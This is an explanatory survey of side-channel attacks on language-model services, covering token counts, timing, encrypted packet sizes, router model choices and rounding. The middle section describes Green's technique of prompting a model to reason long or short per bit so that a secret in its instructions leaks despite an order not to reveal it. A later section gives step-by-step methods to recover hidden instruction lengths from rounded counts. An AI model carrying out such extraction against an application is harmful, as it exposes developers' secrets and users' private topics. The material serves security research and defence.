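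The second experiment covered 12 tasks in which a model chose between two labels and explained its choice. The attacker ran 200 examples of each task to find the output length, adjusted for input length, that best separated the two labels. The attacker then classified new answers as longer or shorter than that threshold. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The results depended heavily on the few sample answers in the developer's instructions. When the sample explanations were equally long for both labels, average precision with Gemma 2 9B was only 63% to 67%. It rose by about 15 percentage points when the sample explanations were longer for the label that the model already explained at greater length. The paper's best-known figures, such as 86.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, come from these favourable samples and from five of the 12 tasks. On one task the attack was no better than chance.

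The reported count can reveal a label, but the leak is modest unless the developer has accidentally made it worse. A developer can also reduce it, though not reliably. When Zhang and his co-authors changed "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" on three badly affected tasks, the attack's precision fell from 88.2% to 61.9% with GPT-4o but rose slightly with Gemma 2, from 79.3% to 80.3%.

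### Response time as a substitute for the count

An attacker who can't see the token count can estimate it from the response time. This works almost perfectly on an otherwise idle machine that handles one request at a time. For the four open models in *Time Will Tell*, the correlation between token count and generation time was at least 0.987, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The translation results in the table above came from a client in Ohio and a server in Oregon, so the distance did little to weaken the attack.

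Response times are much noisier on a busy commercial service. For GPT-4o, the correlation between token count and response time was only 0.37, so token count explained about 14% of the variation. The time per token could more than double depending on the load on OpenAI's servers.

The attacker corrected for some of this noise by sending requests to GPT-4o every minute from the same city as the user, to measure how long the service was taking to start an answer and to produce each token. With that correction, the attacker could infer the label from response times with 74.7% precision on average over five days. GPT-4o sent each answer in one piece, so the attack didn't depend on streaming. But the sample explanations again favoured the attacker, and a real attacker may not be able to measure conditions so close to the user's.

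### Reading a secret from hidden reasoning

These attackers observe somebody else's requests and can't control the differences in length, whereas an attacker who writes the prompt can make the difference as large as they like.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer, tested this in May 2026 and described it in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He started with the encrypted blocks of model reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic send to applications that use their APIs and store conversations themselves instead of on the provider's servers. The applications can't read a block but must return it with the next message so that the model can continue from its reasoning. The block's size is visible and grows when the model reasons for longer.

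Green imagined an application with a secret in its instructions and an order never to reveal it. A malicious user asks the model to think about one bit of the secret, doing a simple calculation if the bit is 0 and a very long one if it is 1. The model never states the secret, and its visible answer is the same either way, but the amount of hidden reasoning differs.

In his test, the long calculation was a checksum, and the secret was one byte, or eight bits. He ran ten trials for each bit, 80 in total, and could tell the ones from the zeros by the amount of reasoning. Response time gave a very similar signal. This matters because users of ordinary chat applications can always time an answer, even though they see no encrypted blocks or token counts.

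The attack is slow. At ten trials per bit, a secret of 200 characters would take 16,000 requests, and even at one trial per bit it would take 1,600. Short secrets such as passwords are more realistic targets than long instructions.

Green also hoped to extract the providers' own hidden instructions, but this failed. He concluded that the GPT and Claude models have no such instructions when used through the API, although they will invent plausible ones for a persistent user. ChatGPT and Claude's own website do have them, but he didn't test either. He therefore showed that an application's secrets can leak, and left open whether the providers' secrets can. (He also tried to get the text of the reasoning itself out of the encrypted blocks, which is a separate attack.)

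Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change the outcome. Anthropic saw no security problem but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought this was a fine decision but was less confident that developers would take enough care.

Anthropic's position is defensible, because a developer can avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the instructions. It would be harder to defend if the application couldn't work without the secret, as when it needs another person's records. Better encryption wouldn't help, because the leak comes from how long the model reasons. Green's only suggestion for stopping the leak is to have models check whether a request is allowed before they reason about it, but this check often requires reasoning too.

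Rounding wouldn't help much either. If OpenAI rounded its reasoning count to the nearest 1,000 tokens, an attacker would have trouble detecting a 500-token calculation, so they would ask for one that takes 5,000.

Removing the reasoning count altogether would achieve even less if the usage record still includes the output total, because the customer can count the tokens in the visible answer and subtract them from the total. If the total is 3,300 and the answer has 300 tokens, the model used 3,000 for reasoning.

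### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network does not see the usage record but often gets more detail than it contains. When a service streams an answer, encryption hides each piece of text but not its size.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes an example in which the company asked a model about Portugal and captured the reply. The packet containing the token "Port" was 95 bytes long, and the next one, containing "ug", was 93. Each packet had 91 bytes of data besides the token, so an eavesdropper can subtract 91 to learn that the tokens had four and two characters. Counting the packets also gives the number of tokens.

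Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, turned these lengths back into text. This is difficult because many words have the same length. In their example, the sentence "She has a ___ and a ___" has nearly 800,000 grammatical solutions when the first gap takes a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun.

Researchers trained a language model to guess sentences from sequences of token lengths. The model learned the assistant's style and stock phrases from sample conversations, and used its guess for each sentence as context for the next. It accurately reconstructed 27% of the responses and identified the topic of 53%. The researchers demonstrated the attack on traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

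Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied greatly on other responses and models. They also pointed out that an eavesdropper can't tell whether a reconstructed sentence is almost perfect or has only the conjunctions right.

The timing of the stream can leak information too. Many services save time by having a fast method propose several tokens, which the main model then checks together. The model accepts more of the proposed tokens when the text is predictable, so predictable text arrives faster. According to the abstract of their paper in Bruce Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used this to identify the topic of a conversation on open-source systems with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could infer the user's language or tell specific messages apart.

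### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an internet provider or a government could, without reconstructing any text, pick out the people asking about one particular topic, which is a narrower question than the one Weiss and his colleagues asked.

The topic was whether money laundering is legal. The two researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets in each reply and trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the topic. They kept a fifth of the money-laundering questions out of training, so they could test the classifiers on wordings that weren't in the training data.

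Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The paper's main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision at every level of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% on this data.

The best classifier for each model scored between 71% and 100%. According to the paper's text, 17 models had scores above 98%, but its results table lists only 13 at 98% or higher. Packet sizes were more informative than timing for most models, and classifiers that used timing alone never scored above about 85%.

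McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper could detect a rare topic, assuming that only one conversation in about 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 20% recall, which means the eavesdropper would find a fifth of the conversations about money laundering and flag no others.

That projection is much less certain than it sounds. For several models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, exactly as it would after a single false alarm in a test with about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions. One false alarm in 2,340 scales to 4.27 in 10,000. With an expected 0.5 correct detections at 50% recall, precision is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5%.

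"100% precision" probably means that the classifier made no mistakes in about 2,340 attempts. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 2,000 would pass such a test almost a third of the time. At 20% recall and with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every real target, it would flag 25 innocent conversations for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or warn that their figures are extrapolations and should be read conservatively.

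The test was also easier than real surveillance in some ways. Every target was a single short question about the same topic, while real conversations have many turns and mix topics. But the attack on GPT-4o kept improving with more training data, and someone watching the same person for weeks could combine many weak signals. Whisper Leak is strong evidence that traffic reveals topics, but it doesn't establish that a government could use the attack on millions of people without huge numbers of false alarms.

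### Padding, batching and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to disguise a stream. Random padding adds meaningless characters to each piece of text, so its size no longer matches the token's length. Batching sends several tokens together. Packet injection mixes fake packets with the real ones.

These are the main results, all for versions of GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was especially hard to protect:

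| Defence | Service | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding figures come from Microsoft's live service, while the researchers simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. They judged that padding probably made the attack impractical with current methods. That may be right for rare topics, where a few extra false alarms make the results unreliable, but the improvement is small. The same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on this model in the main experiment, before Microsoft added any padding, so the scores differed more between the two rounds of data collection than they did with and without padding.

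Random padding disguises the size of each token but doesn't change the timing or number of messages. In Cloudflare's published example of a padded stream, seven tokens arrive as seven messages, so an eavesdropper can count them as easily as before.

Batching worked better for most of the other models in the simulation, where groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. But some services that already batched their answers were still vulnerable. The attack scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 84% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent almost 18. Providers also dislike larger batches because they make the text appear in bursts.

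When the classifier used only packet sizes, injected packets reduced its score on xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% but made no real difference on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The extra packets also doubled or tripled the traffic.

Defences for ordinary web browsing have a similar history. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), many of them disguise either the sizes or the timing of packets, and attackers have broken them by using whatever they left undisguised.

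### What providers deployed, and the tests since

Cloudflare acted first, in March 2024, after Weiss and his colleagues contacted it. It added a field called `p`, filled with a random number of characters, to each piece of a streamed answer. The field protects both the models Cloudflare hosts and traffic that passes through its gateway to other providers.

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported Whisper Leak to them in June 2025. OpenAI had its fix in place in August and Microsoft in October. xAI and Mistral also deployed fixes. Some other providers declined, and several never gave a substantive reply.

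Padding by the model provider often doesn't reach the user. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines chat applications that companies build on other companies' models. The provider may send padded or batched text to the application's server, but that server typically removes the padding or batching and streams the answer to the user's browser one token at a time. An eavesdropper near the user can therefore still see the token lengths.

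The *NetEcho* team measured this by training a classifier to choose among ten medical or ten legal topics:

| Where the eavesdropper listened | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's API, which batched its tokens | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on GPT, which streamed single tokens | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| A chatbot built on a server with padding, which streamed single tokens | 91.6% | 89.6% |

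The researchers built their own padded server because few providers offered padding at the time. Their medical prompts all listed symptoms and then possible diseases, which probably made the topics easier to recognise. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than the percentages. It shows that a developer who wants protection has to pad the last part of the data's route too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google batched and padded the answers in their own chatbots. *NetEcho* describes the two measures together as the only complete defence among those it surveys, and does not test an attack against them.

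Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected traffic from 60,000 requests to ten open models on their own hardware. Their classifier put prompts into one of six categories, such as summarisation or code generation, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. Each category had only ten different prompts, so some of that accuracy may come from recognising particular prompts. The study confirms that unprotected streams still leak, but it doesn't test the padding that commercial providers now use.

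There doesn't seem to be a published independent test of OpenAI's padding on OpenAI's service. The best evidence is McDonald and Bar Or's measurement of Microsoft's version, which isn't independent because both researchers worked for Microsoft.

### What hiding the reported count achieves

The benefit of removing or rounding a token count depends on what else the observer can see. It makes no difference against a network eavesdropper or someone who shares hardware with the model, since neither had the reported count. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how a program on one graphics chip can estimate the length of an answer that a model is generating on another chip in the same server. The program measures how long the model keeps the shared memory busy. It can also guess whether the model refused, if refusals are shorter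 than answers. The attack requires a model that keeps part of its data in the server's main memory, but it needs no usage record or network traffic.

Withholding the number of reasoning tokens hides very little from a customer who writes their own prompts. They can estimate it by timing the response, measuring the encrypted reasoning block, or dividing the charge by the price per token. If one of these estimates is too noisy, they can repeat the request or choose prompts that make the difference in reasoning length larger.

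Coarser counts can really restrict only the administrators and colleagues who look at old usage records. These people usually have no recording of the traffic, and they can't time a request from last month or change what their colleague asked. But the provider or gateway would have to coarsen every field that tracks the count. The gateways described earlier often log cost and response time for each request, so rounding the token count alone would leave two good substitutes in the same record.

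To hide length from everyone, a service would have to make short answers look like long ones. For the translation models in *Time Will Tell*, disguising the token count would have made answers take 13% longer on average with M2M100 and MBart50, and 93% longer with Tower, because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as Tower's other languages. The delay would be much longer for reasoning models. To make a question that takes 500 reasoning tokens look like one that takes 20,000, a provider would have to make the user wait 40 times as long for the answer.

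## Model choice and total cost as clues to a user's topics

The length of an answer depends on what the model writes. When a router picks the model, the model name in the usage record depends on what the user asked, so an administrator may be able to infer the topic from the name.

### How routers choose, and where the choice shows up

Routers exist mainly to save money. A cheap model can handle many requests well enough, so the router tries to send only the harder ones to an expensive model. In a sample configuration from LiteLLM, simple requests go to Claude Haiku 4.5, medium ones to Sonnet 5 and complex ones to Opus 5.

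Routers judge requests in different ways. One of LiteLLM's routers scores seven features of the prompt, including its length, technical terms and any code, according to Tin Lo, an engineer at the company. Other routers are small language models trained on examples of which model's answer people preferred, and some routers sort requests by subject. Red Hat's *Intelligent inference request routing for large language models* describes a router that looks for personal information and sends any request containing it to a self-hosted model. This keeps the information away from outside providers, but an administrator can tell from the model's name which requests probably contained personal information.

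By default, LiteLLM logs the tokens, cost and model of each request but not the text, according to its *UI Spend Log Settings*. The sample record in LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking* lists the user, team and model, along with 20 input tokens, 80 output tokens and a cost of $0.000002.

The administrator may know more about which model the router chose than the person who sent the request does. By default, LiteLLM's response gives the router's name instead of the name of the model that answered, but its spend log records the routing decision. OpenRouter names the chosen model in the response and charges that model's rate, so the choice also affects the bill.

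In the survey of eleven systems described earlier, Chen found that the caller's identity is harder to get than the model's name. Cloudflare and Helicone log the model but don't identify the caller by default. Kong and Amazon's cloud service identify the caller only after some setup, although Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, keeps 90 days of events without any.

### Comparing requests of the same length

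Chen's preprint of October 2026 measures how much a router's choice of model reveals about a request's topic, using 1.7 million real requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat contributed 982,067 requests from 97,742 users, identified only by scrambled internet addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M contributed about 754,000 conversation openings, with no user identifiers. Chen used a third of these to explore the data and kept the rest to test predictions written down beforehand.

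Chen ran three open routers on these requests. Two of them, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001 (released by the company Not Diamond in 2023), estimate whether a request needs an expensive model. Chen set both so that half of the non-sensitive requests went to the expensive model. The third, a domain router, labels each request with a subject such as health.

To find out what the model's name adds to the token counts, Chen split each topic's requests into ten groups by length and compared them with ordinary requests in the same groups:

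gap = *p* − (*w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*q*₁₀)

Here *p* is the share of the topic's requests that the router sends to the expensive model. For each length group, *w* is the share of the topic's requests that fall into it (about a tenth), and *q* is the share of ordinary requests in that group that go to the expensive model. The sum in brackets is therefore the share of the topic's requests expected to go to the expensive model if routing depended only on length.

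Suppose there were just two groups of requests, short and long, with half of the medical requests in each. The router sends 30% of short ordinary requests and 60% of long ones to the expensive model. Based on length alone, medical requests should reach that model 45% of the time. If they reach it only 20% of the time, the gap is −25 percentage points.

These are the measured gaps, in percentage points:

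| Topic | Prompts tested | RouteLLM | notdiamond-0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Not seen in exploration | −19 | −17 |
| Self-harm | Not seen in exploration | −19 | −3 |
| Medical | All in WildChat | −33 | −15 |
| Sexual content | All in the test set | +10 | −5 |
| Violence | All in the test set | +7 | −5 |

Routers differ in whether they send sensitive requests to the expensive model more or less often than ordinary ones. RouteLLM sends sexual requests there more often than ordinary requests of the same length, and notdiamond-0001 sends them there less often. The pattern can also change with a router's settings. When notdiamond-0001 sends 80% of ordinary requests to the expensive model instead of 50%, harassment requests reach that model more often than ordinary ones. An administrator who assumed that sensitive requests go to the cheap model would often be wrong, but could check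 by sending test questions through their own router.

The first two rows cover only new prompts because people often send the same prompts repeatedly. In the test set, 61% of the harassment requests repeated a prompt from the exploration data, so they were hardly an independent test. Including repeats widened RouteLLM's gaps to 32 points for harassment and 24 for self-harm. Chen treats the smaller figures as the reliable ones, which seems right, although the decision to separate new prompts was made after the results were known. Repeats mattered much less for medical requests, where RouteLLM's gap was still 31 points with each prompt counted once.

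A smaller gap in percentage points doesn't always mean a smaller leak. When RouteLLM sends only 20% of ordinary requests to the expensive model, the medical gap shrinks to 14 points. Chen's figures imply that about 6% of medical requests then reach that model, compared with 20% of ordinary requests of the same length. At the 50% setting, the rates were 19% for medical requests and 52% for ordinary ones. A call to the expensive model is slightly stronger evidence against a medical question at the 20% setting, because the ratio between the two rates is larger.

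For some topics, an observer who has the token counts gains very little from also knowing the model's name. Knowing RouteLLM's choice raised the AUC by about 0.11 for medical requests and 0.05 for self-harm, but only by about 0.01 for harassment and sexual content. Length alone separated those two from ordinary requests fairly well, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75. Chen first estimated the gain for harassment at 0.18, using a cruder model of length, but withdrew that figure.

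### Whether good routing requires the gap

A good router might treat topics differently, because some subjects are easier for a cheap model. Chen checked this on RouterBench, a set of 36,497 test questions for which the correctness of each model's answer is known. The real routers sent medical, psychology, sexuality and law questions to the cheap model 13 to 42 points more often than other questions. Chen compared them with an ideal router that made the same number of expensive calls but used the known results to choose where the expensive model would do better. It sent those questions to the cheap model 1 to 11 points more often than others.

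So the cheap model's ability in these subjects doesn't explain most of the difference. RouteLLM was 1.3 percentage points less accurate on this benchmark than choosing at random, so it could have treated topics more equally with little loss of accuracy. However, RouterBench's sensitive questions are exam questions, and people may phrase their own medical worries quite differently. Chen didn't test whether the routers were responding to the topic itself or to the wording that tends to go with it. This matters to anyone trying to remove the leak, though not to an observer.

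### What one decision reveals

If the observer sees only which of two models answered, the AUC follows directly from the two rates:

AUC = 0.5 + 0.5 × |*p* − *r*|

Here *p* is again the topic's rate of expensive calls, and *r* is the rate for ordinary requests, without adjustment for length. For medical requests with RouteLLM, *p* is 0.192 and *r* is 0.5, a difference of 0.308, and the AUC is 0.654.

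To see why, take one medical request and one ordinary request at random, and guess that the medical one is whichever went to the cheap model. The guess is right when the medical request goes to the cheap model and the ordinary one to the expensive model, which happens in 0.808 × 0.5 = 40.4% of pairs. In half of the pairs, both requests go to the same model. Each of these pairs counts as half a success, which adds 25 percentage points and brings the total to 65.4%.

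The choice of model is weak evidence about the topic of any one request. About 3.3% of the WildChat requests had a medical label. If half of the other requests went to the cheap model, learning that a request went there would raise the chance that it was medical from 3.3% to about 5.2%. An administrator who assumed that any request sent to the cheap model was medical would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

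### What twenty decisions reveal

Weak evidence can add up over many requests from the same person. Chen tested this with medical questions in WildChat, the only data that linked requests to users. The study compared users whose requests were at least 20% medical with users who had asked no medical questions. It left out everyone in between, which made the task easier than it would be in a real company. The simulated observer also had users whose topics were already known, and learned the two groups' typical rates from them.

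After 20 requests, the number of expensive-model calls separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.707 for RouteLLM and 0.66 for notdiamond-0001, compared with 0.54 for the average length of the requests. With the domain router, which chooses a model by subject, the AUC was 0.92, but Chen calls this an upper estimate because the same router had helped select which requests were checked for medical content.

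More requests helped surprisingly little. With RouteLLM, five requests gave 0.684 and fifty gave 0.736. If users had differed only in how often they asked about medicine, fifty should have given about 0.90. People probably have other steady habits that also affect the router. Someone who only asks short questions about cooking might get the cheap model nearly every time too. Observing more of that person's requests measures the habit more precisely, but doesn't show whether it is related to medicine.

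The labels are the biggest weakness in all of the medical results. Language models assigned them, and Chen had decided in advance to rely on them only if at least 85% of the requests labeled medical were actually medical. In the check on WildChat, 70% were. The true figure may be lower, because the reference answers came from Claude, Chen's coding assistant, which could see hints of the labels it was checking. In simulations of labeling errors on the LMSYS data, the medical gap was always in the same direction, but its size ranged from 10 to 23 points.

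The user-level result also missed its target. Chen had predicted an AUC of at least 0.75, but the result was 0.707. An earlier run with poorer labels had just passed, at 0.7515, which Chen attributed to chance after seeing the later result. Chen also identified medical askers from their later requests and tried to recognise them from their first 20, so that the two sets didn't overlap. This gave an AUC of 0.69. Chen deserves credit for listing all the main predictions in the preprint, including those that failed. The scores are all well above chance, but the leak is moderate, and one person has measured it for one topic.

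### Itemised logs compared with totals

The same data show how much an observer loses by seeing only totals. Results for the first 20 requests with RouteLLM were:

| What the observer sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of calls to the expensive model | 0.707 |
| Total cost | 0.65 |
| Total tokens | 0.57 |

The simplified cost counts only the user's own messages and leaves out output tokens. The result is the same whether the expensive model is priced at 20 or 50 times the cheap one. One long request to the expensive model can cost as much as several short ones, which is probably why total cost reveals less than the number of calls.

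With a smaller price difference, total cost would probably reveal even less. If both models cost the same, it would reveal only as much as total tokens (0.57). The credit weights that she-llac recovered for Claude subscriptions put Opus at only five times the price of Haiku, so a company that routes between those two may be closer to 0.57 than to 0.65. But real bills also include output tokens, whose effect is unknown.

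Chen then compared the number of expensive calls with a full itemised log, which has the model and the length of every request in order. This used a different division of the users, so the scores differ slightly from those above:

| Requests seen | RouteLLM, count | RouteLLM, itemised log | notdiamond-0001, count | notdiamond-0001, itemised log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
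| 20 | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.680 | 0.736 |
| 50 | 0.769 | 0.800 | 0.674 | 0.712 |

This seems to be the only published measurement of how much topic information remains when a usage log is reduced to a total. For RouteLLM, the total keeps nearly all of it. The full log adds only 0.021 to the AUC after 20 requests, and most of that gain comes from length, since the count and average length together give an AUC of 0.731. For notdiamond-0001, the full log adds more (0.056). The figures in the last row are rough because they come from only 62 users who frequently asked medical questions.

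Chen concludes that hiding individual records while keeping the bills "offers little protection". That holds for a bill that lists the number of requests to each model, as OpenAI's usage reports and OpenRouter's activity page effectively do. It's too strong for a bill with a single dollar figure, which gave 0.65. Chen didn't test totals that combine several people, such as one bill for a whole department.

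### Changing the router's choices

An operator who wants both routing and logs could change the router's choices so that they reveal less. Chen simulated several ways of doing this with RouteLLM on the WildChat data. The AUCs in the table are for 20 requests, and the last column is the router's own estimate of how much of its benefit remains:

| Defence | Gap for medical requests | AUC from the count | AUC from the itemised log | Benefit kept |
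|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −33 points | 0.718 | 0.739 | 100% |
| Half of all choices made at random | −16 | 0.688 | 0.711 | 50% |
| Equal rates per topic, perfect labels | 0 | 0.597 | 0.610 | 99% |
| Equal rates per topic, cheap classifier | −15 | 0.648 | 0.664 | 99% |
| Budget band of one call either way | −9 | 0.670 | 0.611 | 38% |
| One model per conversation | −32 | 0.687 | 0.697 | 81% |
| One model per user | −20 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 60% |
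| Exact rate per user | −5 | 0.500 | 0.730 | 23% |

The benefit figures deserve some suspicion, given that RouteLLM did worse than random choice on questions with known answers.

Random mixing replaces some of the router's choices with random ones. This is a poor tradeoff because it gives up half of the benefit of routing and barely affects what an observer can infer about a user.

With equal rates per topic, medical requests of a given length reach the expensive model as often as other requests of that length. Within each topic, the router still picks the requests it predicts need the expensive model most. This works very well for single requests if the topic labels are perfect. On RouterBench, it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and cut costs by 2 to 4%. But no classifier labels topics perfectly, and with a cheap one nearly half of the gap remains. The operator also has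 to label every request by sensitive topic and keep those labels out of the logs.

The rates have to be equal for each topic separately. When Chen treated all flagged requests as one group, RouteLLM's tendency to send sexual requests to the expensive model cancelled out its opposite tendency for harassment requests. The average looked fair, but self-harm requests still had a gap of 22 points.

Even with perfect labels, the AUC for users falls only to about 0.60. Users who often ask medical questions may also differ from other people in their non-medical requests, or the labels may have missed some of their medical requests.

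Budget bands limit how far each user's number of expensive calls can drift from half of their requests. If the router keeps choosing the cheap model for someone, their count reaches the lower limit and stays near it, which an observer can see. With a band of one call either way, 60.5% of frequent medical askers were at the lower limit after 20 requests, compared with 34.4% of users with no medical requests. The score of 0.611 for the itemised log is probably too low, because the log contains the count, and the count alone gives 0.670, so the attack can't have made good use of the log.

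Some routers can keep the same model for a whole conversation. LiteLLM has an option to do this for each session, to preserve the prompt cache. This protects privacy very little, because the router still chooses a model for each new conversation. Keeping one model for each user leaves only one choice to observe, but the router then no longer chooses models based on what returning users ask.

### Why every second decision survives

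The exact rate per user is the only defence in the table that brings the count down to chance. After every second request, the user must have had exactly as many expensive calls as cheap ones. The count after 20 requests is then 10 for everybody, so it reveals nothing. (After an odd number of requests it still reveals one decision. The AUC after five requests was 0.63.)

The ordered log is another matter. The user starts with no calls of either kind, so the router can choose freely for request 1. If it picks the cheap model, the rule forces request 2 to the expensive one to restore the balance, and vice versa. Now the numbers are equal again, and the router can choose freely for request 3. Here is how that might go for someone whose requests mostly look easy:

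| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router's preference | cheap | cheap | expensive | cheap | cheap | cheap |
| Model in the log | cheap | expensive | expensive | cheap | cheap | expensive |

The router chose the model for the odd-numbered requests (1, 3, 5 and so on). Each even-numbered request went to whichever model the previous request had not used, so it contains no new information. An observer who ignores the even-numbered requests is left with ten routing decisions from twenty requests.

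Chen's original attack, which treated all positions alike, scored only 0.532 on the itemised log, close to chance. After noticing the pattern, Chen wrote an attack that used only the odd positions, which scored 0.730 after 20 requests and 0.793 after 50. Without any defence, the scores had been 0.739 and 0.800. The defence removed about three quarters of the router's estimated benefit but barely reduced what someone with the full log could infer.

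The attack assumes that the observer has the log from the user's first request and so knows which positions are odd and which are even. An observer whose log starts later could still find the pairs fairly easily, because the two requests in a pair always go to different models. Two consecutive requests to the same model, such as requests 2 and 3 above, must therefore belong to different pairs, and the observer needs only one such repeat to work out where every pair begins.

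Deleting old logs is a simpler but more dependable defence. LiteLLM lets the operator set an expiry period for its spend log. It can also drop parts of the extra metadata column, according to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*. But the sample record stores the user, tokens and cost outside that column, so trimming it would do little to prevent this kind of inference.

### Replies, and routers in use today

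No independent replication of Chen's finding seems to have appeared. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) mentions it in one sentence, as a reason to check the data practices of gateways as well as those of the model's provider, but doesn't test it.

Chen notified the teams behind the three routers a few days before publishing. Only one, Not Diamond, had replied by 7 October. It had no factual corrections but pointed out that it hadn't actively developed notdiamond-0001 for several years, so the results don't describe its current service.

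The study provides limited evidence about companies now because both cost-saving routers are small, older models and RouterBench's prices date from 2023 and 2024. A router that looks for code and technical terms, like the one Lo describes, might reveal which colleagues are programming but very little about their health. A router that detects personal information could reveal more than any that Chen measured. Chen has planned to test OpenRouter's commercial Auto Router with questions that differ only in topic, but the preprint lists the results as pending.

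## What rounding, totals and noise do to the leak

Coarsening means reporting a figure in less detail, such as by rounding it or adding it to others. Chen's comparison of logs with bills measured how much information survives one kind of coarsening. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures leaks in bits, gives a more general limit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a figure can take *m* different values, an observer learns at most log₂(*m*) bits from a single reading of it.

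An exact token count between 0 and 8,191 has 8,192 possible values, so one reading reveals at most 13 bits. If the provider rounds the count down to a multiple of 64, only 128 values remain and the limit drops to 7 bits. Totals reduce the limit even more. Twenty exact counts could reveal up to 260 bits, but their sum can reveal only about 17.

Many secrets are small enough to leak within this limit. Whether a colleague often asks about medicine is a single bit, well under 7. In Chen's data, the number of expensive calls in 20 requests has 21 possible values, so it can hold at most 4.4 bits, whereas the ordered list of models alone could hold 20. Yet with RouteLLM, the count identified frequent medical askers almost as well as the full log did.

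The limit also applies to one reading at a time, and attackers can often take many.

### Moving a secret across a bucket edge

Suppose an application puts 1,000 tokens of hidden instructions before each question and reports the input count rounded down to a multiple of 64. If we ignore the tokens in the question itself, the user sees 960, so the hidden instructions could be anywhere from 960 to 1,023 tokens long.

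The user then adds text of a known length. With 23 extra tokens, the true count is 1,023 and the reported count is still 960. With 24, the true count reaches 1,024 and the reported count rises. The hidden instructions must therefore have 1,024 − 24 = 1,000 tokens.

There's no need to try every length. Each request can halve the remaining range:

| Tokens added | Reported count | Possible lengths of the instructions |
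|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 960 to 1,023 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 992 to 1,023 |
| 16 | 960 | 992 to 1,007 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 1,000 to 1,007 |
| 20 | 960 | 1,000 to 1,003 |
| 22 | 960 | 1,000 to 1,001 |
| 23 | 960 | 1,000 |

After the first reading, six requests recover everything that the rounding removed. Each of them reveals one bit, well within the limit of seven.

The method works only if the secret stays the same between requests and the user can add a known amount to the same figure, so an administrator reading old logs can't use it. The user can easily measure the added text, for example with OpenAI's token-counting service, which returns the exact number of input tokens for any request, including the formatting tokens around each message.

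Web browsers had this problem years earlier. Browser makers had made the clocks available to web pages coarser, so that a page couldn't use precise timing to learn about a user's activity on other sites. *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times* (2016), by David Kohlbrenner and Hovav Shacham, showed how a page could get around this. The page starts an operation just after a clock tick and, when the operation finishes, counts how many small steps of known duration fit in before the next tick. Fewer steps mean the operation took longer. Techniques like this increased the effective resolution of coarse clocks by two orders of magnitude. The paper also described ways to measure time without a clock.

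The cached-token counts of OpenAI's older models look vulnerable to the same trick. According to OpenAI's caching guide, each prompt begins with a hidden system message of instructions from OpenAI, although Green, as described earlier, had concluded that the API models have no such instructions. On GPT-5.5, cache end points are 2,048 tokens apart, counted from the start of that hidden message, and OpenAI subtracts the hidden tokens before rounding the cached count down to a multiple of 128.

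If the hidden message had 300 tokens, the first of these points would come 1,748 tokens into the visible prompt. A user who sent a 1,747-token prompt twice would see no cached tokens, but a 1,748-token prompt would show 1,664 on the second attempt. Although the count is rounded, the user could find the point from the prompt length at which cached tokens first appear, then subtract 1,748 from 2,048 to get the hidden message's length of 300. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. A test would need some repetition because a request can miss the cache by reaching the wrong machine. The length of an instruction message is also not very sensitive information.

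A quota shown in whole percent can be attacked in nearly the same way. For one of the Claude plans, she-llac found a limit of 3,300,000 units. If each request uses 500 units, the display moves by one point every 66 requests. A subscriber who counts requests from one step to the tenth step after it gets 660, give or take one. Ten points therefore equal 330,000 units, give or take 500, which gives the limit to within about 0.15%. Using smaller requests near the first and last steps would narrow it further.

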